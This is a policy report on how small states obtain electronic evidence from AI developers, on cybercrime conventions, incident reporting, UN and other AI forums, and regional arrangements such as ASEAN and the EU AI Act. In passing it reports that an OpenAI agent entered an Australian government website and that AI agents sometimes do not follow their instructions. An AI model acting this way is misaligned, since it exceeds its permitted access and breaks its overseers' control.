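An American presidential review group estimated in 2013 that such requests took about ten months on average, and European practitioners still describe waits of several months to more than a year, but the two preservation periods total only six months. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) found that judicial authorities inside and outside the EU consider the formal channels too slow and sometimes lose evidence because of the delays. Direct requests do better, and 76% of those from EU authorities succeeded in 2024,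 the highest rate since the series began. However, 82% of them went to Google and Meta, which have had years of practice.

AI developers still receive few requests, though the number is growing fast.

| Company and period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
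| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in about two thirds of cases and Anthropic in 9 of 22. The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The totals don't separate small states from large ones, and the low numbers may mean that police rarely think to ask chatbot companies for data.

Some countries have a faster way to get data. Britain and Australia have agreements with Washington that let their police request it directly from American companies, including content. Since August 2026, EU rules have required providers to answer orders from another member state within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, and to appoint a representative in the EU. Estonia benefits greatly from these rules, but Rwanda and Switzerland are not covered by them. American companies may receive EU orders for content that US law forbids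 them to hand over.

### Two cybercrime conventions

The Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened in Budapest in 2001, makes requests like Rwanda's easier. Its members must outlaw hacking, computer fraud and child abuse images, give their police powers to preserve and search data, and keep a contact point open day and night. Two members with no legal assistance treaty between them can use the convention as the basis for requests. Rwanda has been able to do this with the United States since joining in 2025.

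The Convention on Cybercrime had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Half of the 14 newest parties have fewer than 10 million people, including Kiribati, Vanuatu and Grenada. Membership doesn't guarantee capacity, and only 54% of the world's states had specific powers to secure electronic evidence broadly in place at the end of 2025, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*.

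A second protocol to the convention would give states a more direct way to get electronic evidence from abroad. According to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe adopts second additional protocol on electronic evidence*, it provides for direct requests to foreign companies for subscriber data, faster exchanges between governments and rapid help in emergencies. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and by June 2026 it had four, from Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia. Three of those countries have fewer than 10 million people. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had signed but not ratified, so on this measure the large states are delaying the protocol.

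The UN Convention against Cybercrime is meant to cover countries that will never join the Budapest Convention. Russia proposed it in 2017, the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and 72 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It allows states to share electronic evidence of any crime that carries at least four years in prison, whether or not the crime involved a computer. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime expected the convention to quickly get the 40 ratifications it needs. But Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatures and only three ratifications by early December 2026.

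The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Qatar opted out of Articles 14 to 16, the ones closest to the Grok scandal, which deal with child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Rwanda signed in 2025 and Estonia in June 2026, but Singapore had joined neither convention by late September. The United States has not signed the UN convention, so even after the convention takes effect, it will not give anyone a new way to obtain OpenAI's or Anthropic's records.

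Human rights groups object mainly to the four-year threshold. A government that punishes criticism with four years in prison could ask other members to help it identify a critic. The convention lets states refuse some requests, but a ministry with two lawyers may struggle to spot the ones it should refuse. Switzerland argues that the safeguards are sufficient and decided on 4 December to sign, though it will examine possible reservations before ratifying. Its government takes credit for provisions on human and procedural rights. Hediger reports in *Bundesrat will UNO-Konvention gegen Cyberkriminalität unterzeichnen* that authorities may use the powers only to prosecute a suspected crime, not preventively, and that Switzerland can still refuse to cooperate in individual cases.

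Governments are already arguing about a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Chinese proposal to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. China would also extend liability to payment and technical services that should have known about a customer's crimes. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI along with extremism and offences about "historical content". States are due to discuss in January 2027 whether to negotiate a protocol. Norway and New Zealand, both small states, are among those urging restraint.

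They have the better argument. The existing convention applies whatever technology is used, so it already covers deepfake fraud. An international offence of AI falsehood would mostly give states another ground for prosecuting speech. It would not shorten the ten-month wait, which comes from understaffed offices and US law.

### Reporting incidents to one another

Evidence requests begin after a crime. Several governments also want to hear about dangerous failures and new kinds of misuse early enough to protect themselves. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister of state, proposed on 24 September 2026 that countries agree on a few practical things without having to regulate AI in the same way. Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, lists them:

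- credible and more consistent ways to evaluate what models can do, especially in hacking and biology
- shared thresholds at which extra safeguards apply
- reporting of serious incidents and unexpected behaviour
- communication channels that stay open "even when competition is intense"

Tan was speaking in Singapore to a forum on relations with China. The list is modest enough to suit an audience from a rival system, since Beijing and Washington could each accept it without adopting the other's law. Before the speech, an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website with health statistics, which gave states that rely on foreign AI a recent example of why they might want a warning.

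The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, has a similar aim. At a meeting in New Delhi in February, its head, Mathias Cormann, called shared transparency and incident reporting the most important safety infrastructure to build. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records that 25 organisations in nine countries had reported under a code of conduct that the G7 launched in 2023. Those reports describe companies' general approach to managing risk. The next stage would be to share information about failures and near misses, which might lead to an international incident response centre.

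One honest report about a new attack can protect every country that reads it, even if others stay silent, so reporting doesn't follow the weakest-link rule. But the company with the best information also has the most to lose by sharing it, because doing so could damage its reputation and expose it to lawsuits. Small states can report the frauds and hospital failures they see, but they can't look inside the model.

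Accident reports have made flying safer for decades. Under international rules, the country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, however small it is, and the country that built the aircraft must supply relevant information when asked. Neither Tan's list nor the OECD's plan gives a small state a comparable right to a developer's logs after an AI system has done damage on its territory. Without such a right, the state will learn only what the developer or the supplier state decides to tell it.

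## What part do small states play in worldwide AI forums?

Small states take part in most of the worldwide forums that discuss AI, often as chair or host, but none of these forums has produced a right to a developer's logs. A small state could get such a right only through an agreement that the supplier states accept. The closest thing to a binding rule is a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, and it is not yet in force.

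The table compares six forums, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for telecommunications.

| Forum | Who belongs | How it decides | Main result on safety or misuse | Binding? | Small states' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Broad agreement among members | Preliminary report, July 2026 | No | Six members |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | No votes; the co-chairs write a summary | Four areas of agreement | No | Both co-chairs in 2026, one in 2027 |
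| AI summits | Countries the host invites | Each country chooses whether to sign | Declarations and company promises | No | Switzerland hosts in 2027 |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Negotiated treaty | Duties to assess and reduce risks to human rights | Yes, once in force | 14 of the 20 states that have signed |
| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries | Consensus | AI principles, company reports, incident definitions | No | 16 members |
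| ITU | 194 states, with companies taking part | Mostly consensus | Technical standards | No, for AI | Rwanda's president helped launch its AI commission |

### The scientific panel

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on resolution 79/325, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in August 2025. The resolution created two bodies, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research on what civilian AI can do and what harm it causes. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss the subject with companies, academics and campaigners.

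More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General chose 40 for their expertise, while trying to balance regions, women and men, and richer and poorer countries. No more than two members may share a nationality. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. UN officials do not approve their findings.

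Six members come from countries with fewer than 10 million people: Austria, Cabo Verde, Finland, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Singapore. They hold 15% of the seats, although small states make up more than half of the UN. Their low share matters less than it would in a body of government delegates, and nationality does not reliably indicate what a member knows. Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis both teach at American universities. Singapore's Leslie Teo has led work on SEA-LION, so he has experience building on other countries' models.

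In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list of panel members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. The US delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian member had close links to a state-owned bank. Small states had helped to set up an institution that the leading supplier state opposed, and they could do so without American consent because the panel has no power over American companies.

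In its preliminary report, published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI may help beginners to commit fraud, hack systems and misuse biotechnology, and that sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse are spreading. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. It also identified a lack of expertise to assess frontier models, a problem that most small states share with many richer countries.

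The panel made no policy recommendations. Its co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, argued that recommendations would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

A ministry in Cabo Verde that has nobody to test models gets a free assessment from the panel, which neither supplier state controls. But the panel summarises existing research and does no testing, so its evidence can be old by the time it appears. For example, its figures for the American and Chinese shares of computing power match Epoch AI's from May 2025, more than a year before the panel's report. The panel plans shorter briefs between its annual reports, including one on child safety and another on how well governance measures work.

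### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The next session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists that session's co-chairs as Jihoon Cha of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people.

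Rival blocs can accept a chair from a small state partly because that state has no frontier developer to protect. The chairs run the consultations, help choose the topics and write the summary, but they can't add commitments that governments reject. Civil society groups asked the chairs to include "red lines", such as bans on biometric mass surveillance and on AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

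The co-chairs instead reported four areas of emerging agreement, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, but countries have to weigh its risks and need the capacity to use it as well as access.
- Gaps in connectivity, computing power, data and skills affect which countries benefit, and closing them takes sustained investment.
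- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These points contain no red lines, deadlines or sums of money. López had said before the meeting that the process aimed to produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. By that standard the first session achieved little, though two days was too short for so many governments to negotiate commitments. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* credits the session with bringing the power of a few companies and the weak capacity of poorer countries into a high-level meeting of governments. Campaigners had raised both issues for years.

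Part of the difficulty was that governments and other groups had different priorities. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first.

Governments also disagreed about human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no mention of human rights in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay did mention them. Yet Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 when the Assembly appointed the panel in February. A small state that speaks for a large bloc gets more attention than it would alone, but it has to present the bloc's position and keep its own for a separate speech.

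EJIL: Talk! considered universal access to AI, together with the ability to set conditions on it, the theme most likely to lead to commitments. Small states had just seen how insecure their access was. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, addressed the Dialogue a week after Washington lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. She described Singapore's experience with infrastructure, data and public trust, and compared governments to gardeners (Teo, 2026, *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Intervention*). She did not mention the shutdown or ask supplier states for any guarantee. Singapore had reason to be tactful, since it depends on American companies for chips and models.

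### From Bletchley Park to Lake Geneva

The AI summits began outside the UN, and each host decides whom to invite. Twenty-eight countries, including Ireland, Rwanda, Singapore and Switzerland, signed a declaration at the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. They agreed that frontier AI could cause serious harm, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also backed a scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report.

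The summits produced their most specific result on misuse in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised to say at what point a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release the model if they could not keep the risks below that point. The British and South Korean governments announced the promises. They are voluntary, and a small state has no way to enforce them.

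Later summits attracted more countries but produced less agreement on safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris declaration in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi a year later, 86 countries, including the United States and China, initially signed a declaration built around voluntary measures. The United States could sign because the declaration imposed no obligations, even though Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that Washington rejected global governance of AI.

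Hosts have also changed the focus of the summits. Britain held a "safety" summit, France an "action" summit and India an "impact" summit, with growing attention to investment and development. Switzerland could also shape the agenda when it hosts the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the two priorities as prosperity for all and safe, responsible use. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is leading the preparations. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

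Hosting is a cheap way for a rich small state to influence the discussion. The main event of Switzerland's 2027 summit will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Training a frontier model costs far more. The Swiss government will accept sponsors but says they will have no influence on the agenda or the political results. It could use the agenda to ask suppliers for notice before they withdraw a model, or for the incident reports that Singapore wants. The published priorities are broad enough to include these requests but don't commit the government to making them.

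### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Each party has to make sure that AI activities, from design to retirement, respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention's main duties are to:

- assess risks to human rights, and prevent or reduce them, before and during use
- record enough about important systems for people to challenge decisions that affect them
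- give people whose rights a system has violated an effective way to complain
- consider a moratorium or ban on uses that are incompatible with human rights

These duties apply directly to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For all other companies, each party may either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU will apply the duties through its own AI law. Letting each party choose weakens the convention for a dependent state, because the choice covers most companies that build frontier models.

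Under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, as long as those activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could affect people's rights. Even if the United States had been a party in June 2026, it could have argued that the national security exception covered its order to Anthropic. The convention protects people from harmful uses of AI, but it does not give any country a right to buy AI.

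Twenty states and the EU had signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence by late October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. According to the encyclopedia article of the same name, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and takes effect a little over three months after the fifth. The EU is not a member, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members.

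Fourteen of the twenty signatory states have fewer than 10 million people. They include Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and all three states that signed in 2026: Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania. All but Uruguay are members of the Council of Europe. Any four of those thirteen members could therefore bring the convention into force without help from a large state, whereas large states have held up the Budapest Convention's protocol on electronic evidence.

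Small states may need to change their laws before they ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, so they have a practical reason to wait. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify it and asked officials for a draft law by the end of 2026. Estonia hasn't signed separately, but the EU's ratification covers it in areas where the EU has authority. Singapore and Rwanda have not signed.

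### Principles and standards

The OECD's AI principles, adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, call for AI to be transparent, secure and accountable, but they are not binding. Sixteen of the OECD's 38 members have fewer than 10 million people, though nearly all of those are rich. Because the organisation decides by consensus, Estonia can object to a text as effectively as the United States can.

Voluntary OECD texts can become law elsewhere. The EU based the definition of an AI system in its AI Act largely on the OECD's, so wording from a non-binding document now matters to companies that sell in Europe. The OECD has had less success keeping political attention on the reports companies give it about managing AI risks. It updated the reporting framework in May 2026 to draw on more sources of data, but according to Tanner and colleagues, G7 leaders did not mention the process in their statements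 the following month, although the G7 had started it.

Almost every country belongs to the ITU, which is best known for technical standards. Its AI for Good summit in Geneva includes work on testing and benchmarking AI, but countries and companies may ignore the resulting standards.

In July 2026 the ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, launched the AI for Good Global Commission with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include leaders from Estonia, Iceland, Namibia, Singapore and Togo, as well as executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Few other forums bring small states' leaders together with so many of the companies they depend on. But the commission made the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority. That priority fits the needs of much of Rwanda's population, but it leaves out safeguards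 and the terms on which companies can withdraw a model.

### Who takes part now

In 2024 the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI counted how many countries had joined seven major AI initiatives, including the OECD's principles, the Bletchley declaration and the talks on the Council of Europe's convention. It found that 118 countries, most of them developing countries, had joined none, while the G7 members had joined all seven.

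Nobody appears to have repeated the count, but later figures show wider participation.

| Measure | Countries |
|---|---|
| Signed the Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28 |
| Signed the Paris declaration, 2025 | about 60 |
| Signed the New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 86 at first |
| Voted or abstained on the UN panel, February 2026 | 121 |
| Sent delegations to the UN Dialogue, July 2026 | 163 |

The last figure is from the UN. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* adds that more than 60 ministers and 3,000 participants attended. EJIL: Talk! gives higher figures of nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 participants. On either count, most of the countries that the advisory body found were in none of the seven initiatives have now taken part in at least one global discussion.

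However, the 2024 count covered participation in specific initiatives, a stricter test than sending someone to a two-day meeting. More than 100 UN members have not signed even the New Delhi declaration. Attendance is an even weaker measure at large public events. The ITU's 2025 summit drew over 9,000 people, 76% of them from developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025), but those figures don't show who influenced the results.

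Small states are still left out of some smaller forums. France invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt to join the G7's discussions in June 2026, and all five have far more than 10 million people. At that summit, governments discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. The EU represented Estonia, but nobody represented Singapore or Rwanda.

### One delegate and two meetings

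On the Dialogue's first afternoon, the session on AI's opportunities and effects ran at the same time as the one on closing gaps between countries, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A one-person delegation had to choose between them. The ITU's summit opened the next day, and a UN forum on the information society ran all week.

The overlap was partly deliberate. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) shows that the resolution placed the Dialogue alongside the ITU's summit in 2026 and a UN science forum in 2027. This saves airfares but makes each week busier. Moving to New York in 2027 should help the smallest countries, because nearly every UN member has a mission there, while some have none in Geneva. But their diplomats in New York usually cover many subjects and may have little time to read a technical report before a debate.

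If a Pacific island government sent two officials to Geneva for six nights, with flights at $4,000 each and hotels and meals at $300 per person a night, the trip would cost $11,600. Three such trips a year would cost about $35,000, which most governments could afford. Staff time is harder to replace. Even the largest of the island data protection teams that Shareef described would lose 40% of its technical staff for a week. Travel grants helped some people from poorer countries. CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance* describes one scheme that paid for flights and up to three nights in Geneva, but it was for civil society experts, not government delegations.

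UN members have equal votes in the General Assembly, but some don't or can't use them. In the vote on the panel, 72 of the 193 members recorded no position, and the official account doesn't give their reasons. A member can also lose its vote if it falls two years behind on its contributions. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had paid enough to get below that limit.

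Expertise is the most serious shortage because money can't fix it quickly. A delegate who can't judge whether a safety test is convincing has to rely on the developer or a larger country. The UN panel's reports and joint positions with other countries help with this. Small states can also prepare together through groups such as Digital FOSS. Speaking through a bloc saves work, but it usually means accepting the position of its larger members.

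### Equal votes and the power to bind

Supporters of universal forums argue that these are the only forums where small states count as much as large ones. Speaking for a small state in February, Teo (2026) said in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo* that the UN's special value is its "legitimacy and inclusiveness". The vote on the panel supports this view. Saint Kitts and Nevis had a vote equal to that of the United States, which lost. The host of an invitation-only forum could have left Saint Kitts and Nevis out.

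An equal vote in the General Assembly gives small states limited influence over AI, because its resolutions on AI do not bind states or companies. The Dialogue takes no votes. Sceptics therefore argue that small states are spending scarce time on forums that cannot constrain the governments and firms they depend on.

American conduct in 2026 supports the sceptics. The United States opposed the panel, sent a White House adviser rather than a senior official to speak in Geneva, and cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models without going through any international body. It put more effort into Pax Silica, its own partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, which had 24 signatories after a June summit in Washington. At a July meeting of experts and officials, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants said many of those signatories wanted reassurance about access to American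 frontier models. Those countries evidently think they will get more from Washington than from the UN.

China speaks more warmly of the UN. It urged the panel to treat capacity-building, which many developing countries also want, as a "core issue". It is also building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July. Participants in the same meeting of experts doubted that the organisation had yet produced clear commitments. Beijing gives up little by supporting the Dialogue, because the Dialogue cannot require Chinese developers to test their models or give foreign governments their logs.

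Universal forums cannot bind supplier states against their will, as sceptics rightly say, but smaller forums have not done so either. The summit declarations, the OECD's principles and the companies' promises in Seoul are all voluntary. The Council of Europe's convention has an exception for national security, and the United States has not ratified it. A small state that stopped attending UN meetings would save time, but it would find no binding rules elsewhere and would be left to bargain with suppliers directly, where its size is a greater disadvantage.

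A different difficulty for supporters is that equal votes do not necessarily produce more safety. Most UN members are developing countries, and many care more about connectivity and skills than about tests for dangerous capabilities. That priority is reasonable for Rwanda, but it means a majority could vote for better access and postpone work on misuse.

Child protection is the most likely exception. The Dialogue's co-chairs found agreement on it, and the G7 called for coordinated action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Governments with very different views on free speech and development can all support that aim, and most already have criminal laws on it. Agreement on hacking or biological weapons would be harder because it would require outside checks on the most valuable models. At the July meeting, participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless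 Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models.

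## What do small states arrange among themselves, in their regions and in trade agreements?

Small states can make agreements with one another without waiting for the United States or China, and a smaller group can go into more detail than a meeting of 193 governments. But almost none of the countries in these groups builds frontier models, so most of their agreements cover how people use AI and do not bind the companies that make it. The main exception is the European Union, whose AI Act also puts duties on developers.

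### Digital FOSS and its playbook

The Digital Forum of Small States (Digital FOSS) is the branch of FOSS for digital ministries. The head of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital economy, launched it in Geneva in October 2022, according to IMDA's *Digital Forum of Small States (Digital FOSS)*.

Singapore runs most of the activities of the Digital Forum of Small States (Digital FOSS). Ministers, ambassadors and officials met behind closed doors at a technology summit there in May 2024. Josephine Teo chaired the meeting and wrote the summary, MDDI's *Digital Forum of Small States Ministerial Dialogue* (2024). The participants agreed that the Global Digital Compact, a UN text then under negotiation, should deal with the problems small states share. Digital FOSS also offers a one-week course for senior officials and UN ambassadors and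 another for mid-level officials. More than 25 countries had taken part by September 2024.

That month Teo launched the group's best-known product, IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which Singapore compiled with Rwanda. It acknowledges help from 24 other countries, so about a quarter of FOSS contributed. Estonia's economics ministry wrote that small states "often lack key capabilities such as high-performance computing" and should build open-source tools that others can reuse. A Libyan official said that some small states are advancing quickly while others "are still feeling their way".

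Most of the advice is about adopting AI. Governments should train specialists and the wider workforce, choose a few priority industries, run pilot projects in public services and give small firms a safe place to experiment. Rwanda, for example, has about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, so a chatbot guides call-centre nurses through questions that help them identify the most urgent cases.

On safety, Singapore and Rwanda suggest starting with existing laws, such as those on personal data, and adding guidelines for industry. They also recommend free testing tools, and both their examples come from Singapore. To address AI's social effects, they mainly recommend education. Malta, for instance, has added AI ethics to its national school curriculum.

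The playbook covers misuse only briefly. None of its thirteen "focal points" is about misuse, though it mentions cyberattacks and misinformation as examples of risk, and scams as a subject for public awareness campaigns. It gives no advice on getting evidence from a foreign AI company or on what to do if a supplier withdraws a model. For work that isn't sensitive, it recommends renting computing from cloud companies because that is flexible and cheap. This was reasonable advice in 2024, but after June 2026 a ministry would also want to know how to keep a service running without its foreign provider.

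Yew and colleagues see the playbook as a new idea of sovereignty, in which small states gain control through coalitions that combine their demand and talent. That reading is generous, because the playbook calls for shared resources and a stronger collective voice but does not set up joint purchasing, which is how a coalition would combine demand. The closest scheme it describes is the Swiss International Computation and AI Network, which gives research projects access to supercomputers on condition that they publish their results.

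IMDA called the playbook a "living document" and promised regular updates, but no later edition seems to have appeared. No government seems to have publicly described a policy it based on the playbook. Officials may have used it without saying so, since a guide like this is most useful to those drafting a first national strategy.

### ASEAN's guide, network and treaty

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has eleven members, which range from Brunei, with under half a million people, to Indonesia, with about 280 million. Brunei, Laos, Singapore and Timor-Leste have fewer than 10 million each. ASEAN decides by consensus, so any member can hold up a decision.

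ASEAN's members have very different levels of experience with AI. ERIA's *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, a 2025 brief from a regional research institute, found that only six had an explicit AI strategy. Superamanian (2026), in *ASEAN's AI Strategy and guidance for Member Countries*, lists a strategy for all eleven, but includes general digital economy plans.

ASEAN published its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The guide is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that use AI. It advises them to make someone responsible for each system and to decide how closely people should supervise it based on how likely and how serious a mistake would be. It also advises them to test the system, keep monitoring it and tell users that they are dealing with AI. Reuters reported in 2023 that officials had sent a draft to Meta, IBM and Google for comment, which gave some of the companies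 that ASEAN depends on a chance to influence the guide before it was published.

Singapore chairs ASEAN's working group on AI governance, and the guide borrows much of its structure from Singapore's own framework for companies. A 2025 supplement on generative AI closely follows the nine headings of a later Singaporean framework, including incident reporting and ways to show where content came from. Teo describes this work as adapting global norms to the region. For a country like Timor-Leste, a ready-made text saves months of drafting, though it reflects the concerns of a much richer state.

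ASEAN's next project deals more with misuse. In October 2025, under Malaysia's chairmanship, the region's leaders agreed to set up an AI safety network called ASEAN AI SAFE (ASEAN, 2025). Their declaration lists fraud, misinformation and cross-border harms among the risks, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The network will share knowledge, promote good practice and help existing ASEAN bodies write policy. Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem* reports that Malaysia plans to host a permanent secretariat. Cooperation is voluntary, so a government that learns of a new AI-assisted scam can warn its neighbours through the network but is not required to.

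The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) goes further. ASEAN's members signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026 after three years of negotiation. It sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI, and is the group's first legally binding agreement devoted to the digital economy, according to *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026). It takes effect 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027. Binding treaties can include clauses that only encourage cooperation, so the AI provisions may require little of governments. The day after the signing, labour groups in the Philippines complained that the process had lacked transparency (Daily Tribune's *DEFA*).

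DEFA lets countries that are ready start a project while others join later. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, said this would let ASEAN progress "not at the slowest member" but at each country's own pace. This works well for electronic trade documents, because Singapore and Malaysia would both gain from accepting each other's paperwork even if Laos waited five years.

The same flexibility is a weakness in the agreement's cooperation against scams. The large scam compounds are in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos. If those three countries join last, the others will be cooperating mostly with neighbours that were already trying to stop the fraud.

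Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) calls the lack of regional AI regulation a deepening gap and argues for binding governance. Vietnam passed its own AI law in December 2025. More national laws would make a common one harder to agree on, because each government would have to give up part of a system it had just built.

Singapore takes over the chairmanship for 2027. Teo said in June 2026 that Singapore would work to make data move more easily between members and to align their approaches to AI governance, according to The Star's *Singapore to lead Asean AI push* (2026). The word "align" suggests compatible national rules rather than a regional regulator. The working group also wants regional safety benchmarks.

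### Small members under the EU AI Act

Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania together have about 18 million people, roughly 4% of the EU's population. None of them alone could set terms for OpenAI or Google, but all five share the EU's AI Act, which applies to any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever the company is based.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned US framework. The developer must test the model for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover.

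The rules take effect in stages. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready.

| Starts | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers |
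| December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or public benefits (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts (originally August 2027) |

Under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, an Estonian regulator investigating a system that helps decide who receives a benefit will be able to demand the automatic logs that the system's provider holds. If the regulator can't get the information it needs about the underlying general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. No worldwide forum has produced powers like these. They usually don't cover a chatbot that helps a fraudster write messages or an agent that breaks into a website, because neither is usually a high-risk system. In those cases, Estonia would depend on what the developer reports to the AI Office and what the office passes on.

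Estonia also saves money, because the AI Office supervises the frontier models and Estonia's own regulator doesn't need to be able to test them. In return, Estonia has to accept laws it may not like. Most EU laws need the support of 55% of member countries, representing 65% of the EU's population, and Estonia has about 0.3% of that population. Norway and Iceland have even less say, because they belong to the EU's single market but not to the EU, so they adopt many of its laws without voting on them.

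The AI Act does not give anyone a right to be supplied with AI models. A developer can avoid the Act's duties by keeping a model out of Europe, and the Act could not have stopped the US government from cutting off Estonian users in June 2026.

### The Pacific islands

Governments with few staff cooperate very differently. UNDP's *Building Digital Foundations in Small Island Digital States 2.0* (2026) finds that small island states are better connected and have more digital strategies than a decade ago, but that scattered data, weak coordination and a shortage of people to carry out plans limit the benefits.

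In November 2022 a cyberattack on Vanuatu's government network left officials without email and many online services for weeks, and Australia sent specialists to help. Pacific governments could already share warnings through the Pacific Cyber Security Operational Network, which began in 2018 with Australian funding. It connects their computer emergency teams with one another and with those of Australia and New Zealand.

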